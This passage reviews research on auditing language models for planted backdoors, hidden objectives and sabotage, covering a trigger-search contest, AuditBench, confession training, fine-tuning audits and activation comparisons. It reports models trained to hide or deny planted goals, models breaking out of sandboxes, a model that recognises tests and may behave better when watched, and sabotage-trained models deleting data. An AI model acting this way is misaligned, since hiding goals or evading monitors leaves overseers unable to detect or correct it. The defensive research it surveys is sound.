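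The two best teams narrowed the search by comparing the models. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and training changes the embeddings of tokens in the training data. All five models came from the same base model but had different triggers, so the embeddings of the tokens in one model's trigger were unusually far from those of the same tokens in the other four. For four of the models, the winning team cut the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidate tokens, which leaves fewer than a billion possible five-token strings. The team searched these by changing one token at a time and keeping the changes that made the answers worse.

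The five models' average rewards summed to 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. The winners' strings lowered the total to −33.4. The runner-up's strings lowered it to −29.7, and one of them matched a real trigger exactly while another was off by a single character. For one model, the winners found a string that lowered the reward more than the real trigger did but shared no tokens with it, so a search can evidently expose a weakness without revealing what the attacker planted.

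The contest was easier than a real audit because every model had a strong backdoor, the teams knew it was there, and the organisers gave hints before the deadline. Rando and colleagues also point out that a developer is unlikely to have several otherwise identical models with different triggers. But a developer usually has the SFT model from just before the preference stage, and could compare its embeddings with those of the finished model. This might reveal a trigger that is an invented word, but probably not one made of everyday words, whose embeddings also change in uncompromised training.

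### Four teams and a hidden objective

A model can also have a bad goal that needs no trigger. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created an example that is especially relevant to preference training. Their model's goal was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things users would not want.

Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about errors that reward models make. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others it had only read about. Finally, they trained it to hide its goal from people who questioned it.

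Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. This is weak evidence that auditors need more than conversation, because if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team without access.

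The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which *SAFER* applied to reward models. One prompting technique has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues later reused this technique in *AuditBench* (2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that simply asking the model had a 0% success rate in the 2025 study under realistic conditions.

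### Fifty-six models with something to hide

People can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They started from Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and gave each model one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, were easy to see, while others, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in discussions of policy, appeared only in certain situations.

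Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training a model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so they were also trained to deny it, using either SFT or KTO. Combining the 14 behaviours with two planting methods and two hiding methods gave 56 models.

The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. In each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results.

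| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tool that holds test conversations | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A second AI that writes varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A second AI that sets up many user messages for the model to write | 53.2% |
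| A second AI that writes varied pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Without the second AI, the last three tools did no better than ordinary conversation. The agent tended to use them rarely or badly. For example, when it could choose the opening words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would have produced anyway. Some tools made the results worse. A model pushed towards honesty often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

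Tools that examine the model's internal activity did less well overall than the best prompting tools, but sometimes helped greatly. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to particular laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in words.

The way Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and then learned denial through SFT, but in only 22.2% of runs on those that learned from demonstrations and then learned denial through KTO. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

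A model from a corrupted preference stage is probably more like the models that were harder to audit. Poisoned preference pairs show the planted behaviour but seldom describe it, and KTO is a form of preference training. However, an ordinary attacker might not train the model to deny anything, and the models that had not yet learned to deny their behaviour often confessed to it.

The success rates also overstate how useful the agent would be to a developer, who would have to investigate all ten of its guesses. In the tests, an AI judge that knew the answer checked them. And since every model had something to find, AuditBench can't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model.

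### Training a model to confess

Direct questions might work better if the model were more inclined to answer honestly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to be more honest when questioned, using 770 short examples. In each, the model answers a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then says truthfully whether it was right.

Li and colleagues tested the model on four long tasks with a hidden goal. In one, it had to book travel for visitors to a conference while secretly using only one airline, even though this cost far more. The model was instructed to keep the hidden goal confidential. Afterwards, they asked it whether it had a hidden goal.

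The ordinary GPT-4.1 never confessed, so it had an F1 score of 0, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. Honesty training raised the score to 0.98, and the model falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had no hidden goal. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the goal, depending on the task. The training only made hidden goals easier to find, and the model still carried them out as often as before.

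The result is striking for so little training on such a different kind of question, but it may not carry over to a poisoned model. Li and colleagues wrote the hidden goals into the prompt, so the model only had to report something it could read. A goal learned from thousands of preference pairs isn't written anywhere. Some AuditBench models confessed to their trained-in behaviour before learning to deny it, which suggests that a model can sometimes describe such behaviour. Neither study tested the honesty training on a model with a trained-in behaviour. A developer could try it on a copy, leaving the model intended for release unchanged.

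### Auditing agents that read the training data

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) studied services that let customers fine-tune a company's model. The company can see the customer's data and has the model from before and after fine-tuning. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 used the data and both models to give each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

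The agent audited eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones 20 times each. Every attack came from earlier research and got past an ordinary content filter. Some taught the model to answer harmful requests written in code, and one planted a backdoor. The table shows how many of the 160 audits of harmful models raised an alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of the audits of harmless models.

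| What the agent could do | Harmful models detected |
|---|---|
| Question both models | 1.4% |
| Run a standard safety test | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| All of these, plus summarise the data, adapt the safety test and run code | 56.2% |

Questioning the two models was almost useless by itself, because many of the attacks work only when the request has a special form. The agent learned that form from the training data. It could work out a code from a few examples, write a harmful request in that code and compare the two models' replies. In the same way, it found the backdoor's trigger in the data and confirmed that it worked. This improves on the 2024 contest, where the best teams needed several related models to find a trigger.

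The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless models, and the true rate could be around 5%. Raising the threshold to avoid that false alarm would have cut the detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%. In a second, steadier method, ten agents examined each model and another reviewed their reports. With only the data and the ability to question both models, this group detected 49.4% of the harmful models with no false alarms, while a single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%.

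Even an actual false-alarm rate of 1% would burden a large service. Suppose a company audits 10,000 fine-tuned models and 10 of them are harmful. The agent would catch five or six of these and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real. Some of the observed false alarms were understandable, because innocent fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

A developer could give such an agent the preference pairs and the models from before and after the preference stage. The agent would probably detect a strange word recurring in the prompts. Flipped labels without a trigger would be harder to detect, because honest raters often disagree. Egler and colleagues tested only SFT, so the detection rate for poisoned preference pairs is unknown.

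### Comparing internal activity before and after training

The two models can also be compared from the inside. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random pieces of text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they calculated the average change

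$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big(h_j^{\text{after}}(x)-h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\big)$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activation in the middle layer at position $j$ of text $x$. The text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so one might expect the average to be meaningless. But when they added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it wrote, the answers began to resemble the fine-tuning data. After training on false facts about baking, for example, a request for a joke produced something like a recipe. They also translated the average directly into related words.

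An agent running on GPT-5 received this material and was asked what the fine-tuning had been for. The 33 fine-tuned models included some with false beliefs, some trained on bad advice and one with a preference for cats. With five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the fine-tuned models. An agent without the material identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

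Unfortunately, the method seems to depend on the training being narrow. Every example in these datasets shared a theme, and Minder and colleagues found that the models had overfitted to it. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

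This makes the method less likely to find poisoned preference pairs. If 5% of the pairs are poisoned, there are 19 ordinary pairs for each poisoned one. A backdoor might also leave the activations on random text almost unchanged, because the text doesn't contain the trigger. The comparison takes little compute, so it is worth running, but a developer shouldn't conclude much from finding nothing.

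### What developers do now

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, tests compared it with earlier models on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

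The improvement looks large, but the new model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which could explain part of the fall from 39%. For this reason, Anthropic also monitors training, studies the model's internal activity, reviews records of its use inside the company, and has outside groups test it, including the UK AI Security Institute.

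Much of this work now depends on AI agents that test a model through conversation. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one from 2025 that found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test of Anthropic's methods. The company trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide it. The test also included two harmless versions. The auditing tool Petri generated about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which model was which had two hours to study the results.

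The researcher identified all five models correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by tossing a coin for each. The automated report had flagged only the most blatant saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations and had little effect on the averages. If 10 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is only about 2.04. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations, which is also a sensible way to look for a backdoor that a test has triggered only once or twice.

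These saboteurs did not try to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues say their audit still needs to be tested on models that do. Lamerton and Roger found that a narrow loyalty to one person or group, planted in a model, can go undetected in audits that rely only on conversation.

Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has therefore shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

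One of the team's tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. To earn a high reward, a description has to carry information about the activation, but nothing in the training directly requires it to be true or even readable.

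Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations indicated that it considered the scenario contrived. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the descriptions showed recognition of a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of them, the model almost never mentioned being tested.

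Agents with this tool also did better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could sometimes succeed without the model's training data. That would help a developer who had lost the data or didn't trust it. Some of the monitors Anthropic uses on its released models are now based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

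### After a positive finding

If an audit finds that a certain phrase makes a model give harmful answers, the developer can try the phrase on every saved version of the model to see when the fault appeared. If the SFT model refuses and the model after DPO complies, the fault probably came from the preference pairs. A weak backdoor may show up in only a few of the SFT model's answers, so it helps to sample many.

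The developer can then repeat the preference stage from the SFT model, but using the same pairs would plant the backdoor again. If searching the pairs for the phrase doesn't reveal who supplied the bad ones, a few extra training runs might. If one of eight suppliers is dishonest, three runs are enough. Each run uses the pairs from four suppliers, chosen so that no two suppliers take part in exactly the same runs. The combination of runs that produces the backdoor then identifies the dishonest supplier. This method assumes that the backdoor is strong enough to appear reliably, and it fails if several suppliers are working together.

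The alternative is to remove the fault by training the existing model on prompts that contain the phrase, paired with safe answers. This is quicker and keeps everything else the model has learned. But the phrase may not be the attacker's actual trigger. The winners of the 2024 contest found an unrelated string that worked even better. The training may also hide the backdoor instead of removing it, as in *Sleeper Agents*. Even if the repaired model passes 1,000 tests with the phrase, those results are very little evidence about how it responds to other phrases. An audit method that wasn't used in the repair would give better evidence, because the repair could not have trained the model to pass it.

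Retraining is therefore the better choice when the developer has a sound earlier version and knows which data to leave out. Removal makes more sense as a temporary measure, or when the fault began in pretraining and starting again would cost too much. In the meantime, the developer can restore the previous model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, after checking that it doesn't respond to the same phrase.
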